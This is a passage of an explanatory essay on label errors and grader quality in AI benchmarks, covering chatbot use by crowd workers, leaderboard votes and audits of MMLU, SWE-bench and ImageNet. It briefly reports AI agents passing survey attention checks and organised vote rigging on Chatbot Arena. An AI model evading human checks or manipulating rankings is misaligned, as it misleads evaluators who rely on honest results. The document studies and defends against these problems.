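Selection alone can produce much more agreement than this. In an extreme case, a new group of five people labels each item by tossing coins. If the evaluator removes whoever is in the minority each time, the remaining labels agree perfectly and alpha is 1, with only 31% of the labels removed. Yu and colleagues removed about half. Their workers each labelled several tweets, which makes it harder to create agreement this way, but they labelled only about nine on average. With four answer options, MACE must estimate four numbers per worker, and nine labels are too few to tell a careless worker from an unlucky one.

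Yu and colleagues also had AI models label the tweets. The combined human label matched the combined AI label on 36% of them, less than the 46% expected by chance given how often each side used each option. For almost a third of the tweets, the workers thought the author would leave within a day and the models thought the author would stay for more than a month. At least one set of labels must be poor, and it may well be the models'. Yu and colleagues then resolved the conflicts by type, rejecting some labels and discarding the most ambiguous tweets. The alpha of 0.68 therefore doesn't describe the final labels, some of which came from the models.

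They also filtered the models by agreement, dropping two of the six because they agreed little with the rest. The two that agreed most were both versions of Google's Gemini. Their higher agreement may reflect better judgement, or just that related models give similar answers.

Alpha before the agreement filter would have been more informative. Better still, the remaining workers could have labelled a new batch of tweets, with no further removals. Agreement on that batch would show whether the filter had selected reliable workers or only workers who happened to agree on the first one.

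### Graders who answer with a chatbot

Concern about chatbots in crowd work began with writing tasks. According to Xu and Malkin, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise text. Summarising is an unusually tempting task to give to a chatbot, and later figures differ enormously between platforms. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk for repeatedly pasting in outside text or admitting to using AI.

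They couldn't confirm that these people had used a chatbot, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have run many accounts. Even so, the choice of platform seems to matter more than any check an evaluator can add. For ordinary work on Prolific, the better estimate is the 1% of submissions that Sehgal and colleagues observed directly.

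The usual countermeasures against AI use have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants to promise not to use AI, the number they flagged fell from four to zero, which could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, where they blocked copying and pasting, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking AI use also doesn't make people better at the task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 165 crowd workers on another platform agreed with human coders less than AI models did, even with copying blocked and several bot checks in place.

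Grading is harder to protect from chatbot use than writing. A worker who marks answers right or wrong can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and click, without pasting anything or producing text for a detector to examine. Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. In the data from Sehgal and colleagues, removing the few workers who accounted for most of the chatbot use would have reduced the share of affected submissions from 1.0% to 0.4%. But identifying those workers required their ChatGPT histories, which an evaluator doesn't have.

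Filtering by agreement makes matters worse. In the earlier example, three honest workers are each 80% accurate, and two others copy from the same AI model, which is correct 70% of the time. On average, an honest worker agrees with the other four on 65% of items and a copier on 71.5%, because the copiers always agree with each other. The filter would therefore remove the honest workers first.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that gives workers no credit for copying a chatbot. The evaluator has a chatbot label the items too, then looks only at items the chatbot gave the same label, say "right". Within that group, the method checks whether two workers agree more often when their labels are for the same item than when they are for different items. In the example, two honest workers agree 68% of the time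 on the same item and 53% of the time on different items, so they score the difference, 0.15. Their labels evidently contain information about the items that the chatbot's label doesn't capture. A copier marks every item in the group "right", so the agreement rate is the same whether or not the items match, and the score is zero.

This method needs no known answers, but it needs a chatbot whose labels resemble those the workers copied. On two datasets of subjective labels, Zhang and colleagues found that their conditions for catching simple copying held when the copied labels and the comparison labels came from the same model. The cheats in their tests were simulated, and they warn that the method may miss workers who form their own view and then blend it with the chatbot's. The method is also of little use when the chatbot is nearly always right, because honest workers then give the same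 labels as the chatbot and also score close to zero.

A further worry is AI agents that complete whole tasks without a person. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* cites an agent built by Westwood that passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Researchers dispute whether many such agents are at work. A 2026 study cited by Sehgal and colleagues puts them at no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's warnings are overstated. Prolific has a stake in the answer, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the company employs one of the people behind that rebuttal and two of the study's authors. Sehgal and colleagues, who declare no competing interests, also see no existential threat at present, but their data concern people who consult ChatGPT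 rather than agents working alone.

Detecting AI agents from their answers is difficult. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors could recognise answers written entirely by AI and some that AI had revised, but did little better than chance on answers by agents playing a persona. Combining clues from all of a respondent's answers helped. Given one agent and one person, this method would rate the agent as more suspicious about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to select respondents for a closer look, but not to justify refusing to pay them.

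Checks based on tasks that AI agents do badly work better for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents but only 17% of AI agents passed an attention check based on a video. When agents are rare, though, such a check can remove more people than agents. If 10 of 1,000 participants are agents, this one would remove about eight agents and 20 people.

### Anonymous votes on public leaderboards

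Most of these filters can't be used when the graders are anonymous visitors to a website. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. According to LMArena, the site had collected over three million votes on more than 400 models by May 2025. Because visitors ask their own questions, there are no gold answers, and two people rarely judge the same pair of answers.

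The site turns votes into scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model beats another in a share w of their contests, the gap between their scores is

gap = 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

A win rate of 60% gives a gap of about 70 points. If 10% of voters choose at random, the win rate becomes 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59%, and the gap shrinks to about 63 points. Random votes pull every win rate towards 50%, so on average they compress the scores without changing their order.

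Random votes can still reorder closely ranked models when the set of votes is finite. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced 10% of about 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracked three models' ranks. One rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. The shifts in opposite directions look like chance, and the three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes. Nobody knows how many real voters choose carelessly.

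Agreement between graders doesn't help identify careless ones. Zhao and colleagues had four committed computer science students compare answers to open questions, such as how to improve education. The students' Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the quality being judged. If conscientious graders agree so little, disagreement can't distinguish a careless vote from an honest one. The researchers suggest checking whether the model ranking implied by all of a person's votes resembles other people's rankings. This requires many votes per person and would still penalize people with unusual but sincere preferences.

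The top of the ranking can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect a score most because the ranking method assigns them a very low probability. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert graders, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

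This doesn't show that the two votes were bad. Huang and colleagues looked for the worst case, and found one because the leaders were almost tied. They got a similar result for basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team, even though game results aren't careless judgments. An AI model judged the two Arena votes untypical of what users prefer, but removing votes because they are surprising would be another circular filter, and would favour whichever model already leads.

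Hostile votes are a more serious threat, because they all push in the same direction. In the simulation by Zhao and colleagues, when 10% of votes went to a chosen model regardless of quality, each of the three models rose by at least four places. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* also found that a few hundred organised votes among 1.7 million could move a model up or down. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* used an offline copy of the Arena and estimates that roughly a thousand votes are needed.

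The Arena's developers worked on that study and strengthened their defences as a result. The site already had bot protection, vote limits and a check for users with abnormal voting patterns. The study concludes that the added defences make an attack substantially more expensive, but doesn't claim that they make one impossible.

LMArena's operators have been less receptive to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which mainly accused them of letting large companies test many private versions of a model and publish the best score. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they thanked the critics and promised improvements but rejected several claims. One was that the same model had received noticeably different scores when entered twice. The operators replied that the scores, 1069 and 1054, were compatible because their margins of error were about 20 points or more.

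That is a fair answer about chance, and it applies equally to the two-vote result, since models whose margins overlap cannot be reliably ranked against each other. Random voters shrink a 70-point gap by seven points, which is minor compared with margins of that size. But the margins account only for chance, so a thousand hostile votes would shift a model's score without widening its margin.

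## Finding wrong labels by checking them again

Removing bad graders leaves the mistakes of good ones in place, and it isn't possible when a published test comes with an answer key but no record of who labelled what. In both cases, an evaluator has to check items again to find the errors. A test can have thousands of items, so much of the work is deciding which ones to check.

### Asking experts again

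The most direct method is to have experts answer the questions again. MMLU, a widely used test, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), some of its errors are copying mistakes, such as listing C as the answer when the source gives B. Experts re-examined 3,000 questions for that paper, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, and published the corrected set as MMLU-Redux.

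Questions written by experts have errors too. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, a set of original problems that can take a researcher hours or days. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026).

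The new labels can also be wrong, or at least disputable. In the relabelling of ImageNet that found 11.1% of the labels wrong, people drew a box around every object they noticed. An earlier relabelling, in which people accepted or rejected objects that AI models had proposed, gives a figure of 15.7%. Guo found that the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the images, which is about as many as either group considered mislabelled.

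### Questions that better models fail more often

An evaluator can also search existing results for suspicious patterns. When a question's answer key is correct, better models should succeed more often than worse ones. When the key is wrong, better models tend to lose the point by giving the true answer, while a weak model sometimes gains it by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

Suppose six models score 45%, 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% on the rest of a test. On one question, only the models with 45%, 55% and 75% match the answer key. The correlation between success on this question and these scores is −0.68, so somebody should check the key's answer.

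Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give this idea a mathematical basis. They prove that if a model's total score captures all the information in its results about its ability, success on any question must correlate positively with the total and can't correlate negatively with success on any other question. They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the others and had people review the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those 50 questions had real flaws.

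Some of the flaws would be hard to find by reading the answer key. One question asked for the price of popsicles and ice cream bars, and the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread the numeral for seven as three, which removed the right answer from the options. The method also helped a reviewer find 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had missed.

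The method can't catch an error that affects all models equally. If every model fails a question, its scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. A mislabelled question also looks sound if the strongest models have learned the answer key's mistake. And a sound question may correlate negatively with the rest because it tests a different skill. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models built by at least ten organisations, which few new tests have.

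Some tests contain the same question more than once, and conflicting answer keys reveal an error. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a search of 31,312 groups of repeated exam questions, which flagged 27 groups. Only two were real conflicts. In 14 others, the same wording had accompanied different pictures, such as two heart traces, that were missing from the data. The paper treats the two conflicts as a measure of the source's remaining label noise, but this measure misses any wrong key that the examiners reused when they repeated a question.

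### When strong models agree against the key

If several strong models give the same answer and the answer key differs, the key may be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested this on MMLU in a preprint of December 1, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could resolve 63 of these, and the key was wrong in every one.

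One question asked how buying an entertainment system made in China affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the buyer's extra spending and the extra import cancel out in GDP.

The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a third answer for the other. An evaluator who copied the models' answers into the key would have replaced two old errors with new ones.

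Unanimous disagreement with the key is a reliable signal here, but it misses most errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 keys among these questions, and the 12 models unanimously disagreed with only 34 of the original keys. The
other 51 (60%) would have been missed, since a single model can break the unanimity by repeating the key's mistake or making a different one.

The overlap between the two checks also gives a rough estimate of the total number of wrong keys. The models found 40% of the errors that the experts found. If the experts and the models had searched the same questions independently, the models would have found about 40% of all errors. They found 63, so the total would be about 158, or 2.9% of the questions. The two checks found 114 between them, which would leave about 44. The real number is probably higher, since experts and models are both more likely to find the obvious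 errors.

Similarly, most of the images in Guo's data that all 66 classifiers got wrong were mislabelled, but they account for only about a fifth of the wrong labels in ImageNet.

When models unanimously disagree with the key, the key is more likely to be wrong if the models rarely all make the same mistake on sound questions. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and the models unanimously give the true answer on 12 of those 30. If they also all make the same mistake on one of the 970 sound questions, 12 of the 13 flagged questions have a wrong key. If they do so on 50, only 12 of the 62 flagged questions do. In the MMLU study, at most six of more than 5,000 sound questions were answered wrongly by all 12 models, but those were leading models on a test that has become easy for them.

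Weaker models share many more mistakes. For Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, three models answered 1,500 four-option questions about images. On 134, every model whose answer the software could read picked the same option against the key. But when two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions to break the link. They therefore call the 134 questions candidates for review and don't estimate how many keys are wrong. (Wrong keys probably explain part of the 64% to 74%, since two models that give the same true answer both count as wrong when the key is faulty.)

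Asking the same model several times gives even weaker evidence. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers per question from one small model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions, but the shared answer differed from the key on 100 of them, or 13.4%. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were marked wrong. Faults in the key may explain some of the 100 mismatches on MedQA, but a key would have to be very bad to explain the 79%.

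Wang and colleagues also had the model search for evidence against its own unanimous answer and then answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the answers that were wrong according to the key, and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. An auditor could use this challenge to decide which disputes to examine first, but not to settle them, because the model kept most of its wrong answers.

On medical questions, when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, it often points to a poor question rather than a wrong key. In the audit described in *From Small to Large*, all 12 models missed 107 questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same non-key answer. The AI reviewers upheld an objection to 59 of the 94, and in 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the models'. Of the 107 questions, the reviewers judged that 18 had a wrong key, one had an outdated key,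 22 had an equally defensible alternative answer, and 24 were ambiguous or flawed.

Models can also agree because they learned from the same faulty source. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes 59 questions about documents, such as EU laws, that were published with an error and later officially corrected. Five models answered from memory, and when they committed to one version, they gave the erroneous one 45% of the time. All five gave the corrected version on six questions and the erroneous version on three. On one of those three, about plastics that touch food, all five answered that a certain test is not mandatory, although the corrected law requires it. Their agreement would make an answer key based on the uncorrected text look right and one based on the corrected text look wrong.

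When labels depend on interpretation, models may agree with each other on a reading that people don't share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed why students made mistakes in mathematics tutoring sessions. The models' agreement with each other had an alpha of 0.77, but their majority vote had a kappa of only 0.57 with the human reference labels, no better than the best single model's 0.60.

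### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Programming benchmarks usually use hidden tests, rather than an answer key, to determine whether a model's code change is correct. These tests may reject working code because it doesn't use a particular function name, or accept an incomplete solution because nobody wrote a test for the missing part.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a July 2026 audit of the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this process, 200 tasks were judged broken. In a separate review, five experienced software engineers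 examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken.

The engineers' review found faults in 34% of the benchmark, compared with 27% for the agents' review. The largest difference was in tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the tasks, and the agent process did so for 4.1%. In 74% of cases, the engineers' judgements overlapped with the kinds of fault that the agent process identified. The two reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automated analysis before giving a label, though only after forming their own view.

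OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after finding faults in an older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but has withdrawn that recommendation.

Models can also pass broken tasks. A model with a pass rate of 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks. If 249 are broken, it must have passed at least 105 of those. It may have passed because the tests were too lenient, or because it guessed or remembered a detail that the instructions left out. An auditor who looked only at the model's failures would miss all of these tasks.

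### Checking only the failures

Many audits check only the items where a model disagrees with the key, because those are easy to find. The effect on scores can be large. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) studied four datasets for judging whether one text is factually consistent with another. They combined the answers of four language models and compared the result with the original labels on 640 items. Two of the researchers then judged every item where the combined answer differed from the label, without seeing either one.

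The combined models had disagreed with the labels on about 28% of the items. The label was wrong in a little under half of those cases, and in over two-thirds of those where the models were more than 95% confident. That put the label error rate between 6% and 21%, depending on the dataset. With the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. The accuracy of DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model the researchers had trained on original labels from the same datasets, fell from 76% to 73%. It also dropped from second to eighth of nine when the models were ranked by how well they separate consistent texts from inconsistent ones.

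The researchers kept the original label wherever the combined models agreed with it, so any error the models shared with the label stayed in the reference labels and counted as a success. Rechecking could therefore only raise the combined models' measured accuracy, which went from about 72% to 85% in the published figures. If 5% of the unchecked labels were wrong, the models' true accuracy would be about 81%. That would still be higher than the accuracy measured against the original labels, but the improvement would be nine or ten points instead of 13.

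This bias follows from the formula for measured accuracy. Once an auditor has checked all of a model's failures and judged them correctly, no right answer counts as wrong any more, but answers that repeat the key's mistakes still count as right, so

score after checking only failures = true accuracy + share of items where the model repeats the key's mistake

The score after such a correction is never too low and usually too high.

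Checking only one model's failures can also give that model a lead over another. Suppose models X and Y each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the answer key is wrong on 40. X answers 30 of those 40 correctly and repeats the key's mistake on the other ten. Y also answers 30 of them correctly, but repeats the key's mistake on a different ten. Both models score 900 − 30 + 10 = 880, or 88%.

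An auditor now checks X's failures and corrects the 30 wrong keys where X's answer was right. X gains 30 correct answers and reaches 91%. Y was also right on 20 of those questions but gave the same wrong answer as the key on the other ten, so it gains 20 correct answers, loses ten, and scores 89%. X leads by two percentage points although the models are equally good. If the auditor also checks Y's failures and corrects the remaining ten wrong keys, both models score 90%.

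In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, the researchers first went through the wrong answers of a few models and one person, looking for solutions that fitted the clues but were missing from the key. They realised that this was unfair to the other models, so they checked all 532 unreviewed answers that had occurred at least six times. Only three deserved to be accepted, so the unfairness was small.

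Even an audit of every model's failures will miss an error in the answer key if all the models gave the same wrong answer. This matters more when models can easily arrive at the key's wrong answer. If the label is yes or no and the key is wrong, every model that answers incorrectly will match it. In a long calculation, two people or models who make separate errors will rarely get the same wrong result, unless they used the same faulty source.

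*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), which tests models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, is an example of the easier case. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were first marked wrong, but the model was right and had found errors in the human solutions. After these corrections, it got 49 of the 50 right. The corrections all favoured the model, but there is little reason to think that many of its other answers were marked right only because the human solutions contained the same errors.

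### Letting a model check its own answer key

AI models now do much of the checking because they are cheap and can handle questions that few people can answer. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 questions of GSM8K, along with the answer key and some models' answers, and 98% of its objections were correct. But most of the flaws were easy to confirm because they were mistakes by the grading program, such as rejecting "$7.00".

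The risk is greater when the checker is a model that judges the subject matter and its own score depends on the result. It will flag labels that differ from its own answers and miss the errors it shares. Its score rises when reviewers accept its correct flags, because the key has improved. If they also accept some incorrect ones, its score rises further, and related models that give the same answers gain too. Philippov and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-5.5, whose flags determined which items their lexicographers reviewed.

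Several of the audits include safeguards. Nahum and colleagues hid both verdicts from the reviewers so that they couldn't just side with the model. In the medical audit in *From Small to Large*, the checker also didn't see the tested models' answers, and a second reviewer was told to defend the answer key. The audit also mixed in 60 questions drawn at random from those that all 12 models had answered correctly. Without such a control group, readers can't tell whether the checker objects to everything.

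The checker, Claude Opus 5.5, objected to none of the 60 keys. This suggests that it rarely raises false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that the keys are right. Even with a perfect checker, finding no errors in 60 questions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. The checker may also have learned the same mistakes as the models it was checking, in which case it would have approved a wrong key for the same reason that their answers matched it.

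In Guo's audit of ImageNet-A, two AI judges missed most of the wrong labels that a human annotator had found. The judges put the share of wrong labels at 4.0%, compared with the annotator's 10%.

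## What removing disputed items does to the result

The easiest way to handle disputed items is to drop them. An item filter is a rule for doing this, such as dropping every item on which graders disagree or every item to which a reviewer objects. Dropping items with wrong labels makes the score more accurate, but these filters also drop hard items with correct labels, which makes the test easier.

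Suppose the evaluator in the running example drops every answer on which the five workers split three to two. This works well if all answers are equally hard to grade. About 26% of the answers are dropped, and the majority labels on the rest are 99.1% correct, up from 94.2% on the full set. Chatbot A's measured accuracy is 89.3% and B's is 84.4%, close to the true 90% and 85%.

Now suppose a fifth of the questions are hard. Workers grade answers to the hard questions with 60% accuracy and answers to the rest with 85%, which still averages 80%. Chatbot A is right on 70% of the hard questions and 95% of the others, and B on 55% and 92.5%, so their true accuracies are still 90% and 85%. The workers split three to two on 58% of the answers to hard questions and 16% of the others. Removing these split answers leaves a set on which A's true accuracy is 92.2% and B's is 88.3%. Even with perfect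 labels, grading only this set would overstate both chatbots' accuracy and shrink the gap between them from 5 points to 3.9.

A's measured accuracy starts at about 85% whether all answers are equally hard to grade or some are harder. Removing disputed items raises it to 89.3% in the first case and 91.1% in the second. An evaluator who sees only the scores and doesn't know that the true accuracy is 90% can't tell which case applies, or that 91.1% is too high.

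### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench gives an AI model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and asks for a fix. The hidden tests for that fix come from the change that originally solved the problem, so they sometimes require details that nobody could guess. One bug report said that a function ignored an option called "copy". To pass, a model had to make the function warn users that the option was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen after a discussion the model couldn't see.

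OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three reviewers per task. Each reviewer rated from 0 to 3 how unclear the bug report was and how unfair the tests were to valid fixes. OpenAI removed a task if any one reviewer gave it a 2 or 3, or if it had any other major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear reports and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them, including as many of the longest ones as possible.

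GPT-4o solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of the new set. If the 500 tasks are typical of those that survived, it must have solved about 8% of the removed ones (0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × 8% ≈ 16%), so at least some of those were solvable. The low success rate doesn't show that the removed tasks were faulty, because a model would also do badly on sound tasks that were hard.

### Did the test get cleaner or easier?

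OpenAI addressed this question with the reviewers' estimates of how long an experienced developer would need for each task, assuming the task was sound. About 78% of the original tasks would take less than an hour, compared with 91% of those in the new set. But this shift can't explain much of the rise. Even if GPT-4o had solved only tasks that take less than an hour, the larger share of these tasks would have raised its score from 16% to about 19%.

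OpenAI then compared scores within each band of estimated time. If the filter had only changed the mix of short and long tasks, the success rate within each band should have stayed the same. It roughly did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its builders had deliberately made easier. With SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which hold the most tasks.

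This check can't detect a filter that removes the harder tasks within a band. Suppose every task in a band is sound, half are straightforward and half are tricky, and a model solves 40% of the straightforward tasks and 10% of the tricky ones, for a score of 25%. If reviewers wrongly flag half of the straightforward tasks and four fifths of the tricky ones, the score rises to 31%, even though there were no faulty tasks to remove. But even this fairly strong bias raises the score by only about a quarter, while GPT-4o's score doubled, so removing faulty tasks is probably the main reason for the rise.

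The bands are rough. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, cite a small trial in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes to fix four bugs that the reviewers had expected to take less than 15. Brand and Denain also point out that the filter left a biased sample of real programming, in which the report is clear and the solution unambiguous. This bias doesn't matter much when the score is used to judge whether a model can fix a well-described bug, but it matters more when the score is used to predict how the model would handle a vague request from a colleague.

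### What a single veto costs

OpenAI's rule let any single reviewer remove a task. If each of three reviewers independently flags 15% of sound tasks by mistake, the rule removes 39% of sound tasks (1 − 0.85³). Requiring at least two reviewers to object would reduce that to 6%.

A veto lets fewer faulty tasks through. The table shows what happens to 1,000 tasks if half are faulty and each reviewer recognises 70% of the faulty ones.

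| Flags needed to remove a task | Sound tasks kept | Faulty tasks kept | Faulty share of the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 307 | 14 | 4% |
| Two | 470 | 108 | 19% |
| Three | 498 | 329 | 40% |

OpenAI preferred a smaller, cleaner set and conceded that its filter was probably "overzealous". With the error rates assumed here, the veto removes 68% of tasks, about the same as OpenAI's 68.3%, although only half of all tasks are faulty. So the share of tasks a filter removes is a poor estimate of the share that are faulty.

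If reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same tasks, the veto removes fewer sound tasks, between 15% and 39% of them. But more of the sound tasks it removes are then ones that are easy to misunderstand, so the remaining set is more likely to be too easy.

The reviewers disagreed a lot. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reused their verdicts to build a test for automated reviewers, keeping only unanimous cases and removing typical mistakes. This left 1,076 of the 1,699 tasks with a usable verdict on the bug report and 833, less than half, with one on the tests. Newer projects still use a veto, sometimes with AI reviewers. For *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), three AI models read each bug report, and a task stays only if all three rate the report adequate.

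### The faulty tasks that survived

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and reported the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

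In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required the fix to be written in one particular way, such as with a function name that wasn't in the bug report. In another 18.8%, they checked for something that wasn't in the report. For example, one original code change had fixed three separate bugs, and the tests covered all three even though the task described only one.

The auditors looked only at tasks that a strong model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for a model to fail, so the 59.4% figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, since the auditors didn't review the other 362. If one in ten of those is also faulty, the total is about 24%.

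Estimates of the share of flawed tasks in the whole test vary. In 2025, Brand and Denain put it at 5% to 10%, after inspecting 40 tasks that five leading systems had all failed and judging 14 invalid. OpenAI's minimum is higher. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models check all 500 tasks for tests that demand more than the bug report states, and both models flagged 23%. In a trial on tasks with a known verdict, the pair caught 89% of the over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound tasks. However, nearly all leading systems solve those sound tasks, so the pair may raise more false alarms on hard tasks.

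Aggarwal and Hu also show how much the result depends on which tasks an auditor selects. Their two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems had solved. On average, the systems solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The models flagged longer tasks more often, but that gap was more than 50 percentage points at every level of difficulty.

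To check whether the tests were to blame, Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen them, then regraded 2,186 failed fixes for flagged tasks, and 61% passed. Some of those fixes may still be wrong, because loosened tests can also let bad fixes through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen the tests of unflagged tasks, 29% of the failed fixes passed.

Faulty tasks can also inflate scores. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter, which the bug report didn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some tasks or their published fixes from memory. When a test accepts only the published fix, a model that has memorised it has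 an advantage over one that works out a different solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, in which it later found many broken tasks too.

### Keeping only what models get wrong

When models score close to 100%, some benchmark builders make a harder test by filtering in the opposite direction and keeping only the items that current models fail. OpenAI's 138 tasks were a set of this sort, and more than half turned out to be faulty.

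Guo gives a formula for how such a filter changes the label error rate. Take a collection of N items, and let

- π be the share of all items with a wrong label,
- c be the share of the wrongly labelled items that the filter keeps,
- f be the share of all items that the filter keeps.

The collection has πN wrong labels, of which the filter keeps πcN. It keeps fN items in total. The label error rate among the kept items, θ, is therefore

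θ = πc / f

The error rate rises whenever c is greater than f, that is, whenever the filter keeps a larger share of the wrongly labelled items than of all items. A filter that keeps the items a model failed usually does this, because a model that correctly answers a mislabelled item is marked as failing it.

Guo measured the effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, using the relabelling that found 11.1% of the labels wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from Guo's counts.

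| Images kept | Share of all images (f) | Wrong labels among them (θ) | Mislabelled images kept (c) | Correctly labelled images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Those that one classifier gets wrong | 23.5% | 27.6% | 59% | 19% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.6% |

The strictest filter drops four fifths of the mislabelled images, because at least one classifier predicts the same wrong label. But it also drops more than 98% of the correctly labelled images, so 61% of the remaining images are mislabelled. That share is 69% with the other relabelling of ImageNet, which finds more errors.

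A builder of a hard test wants images that have a correct label, show a single object and were misclassified by every classifier, but only 11% of the surviving images meet all three conditions. Another 26% have a correct label but show several objects, so a classifier may have named something else in the picture.

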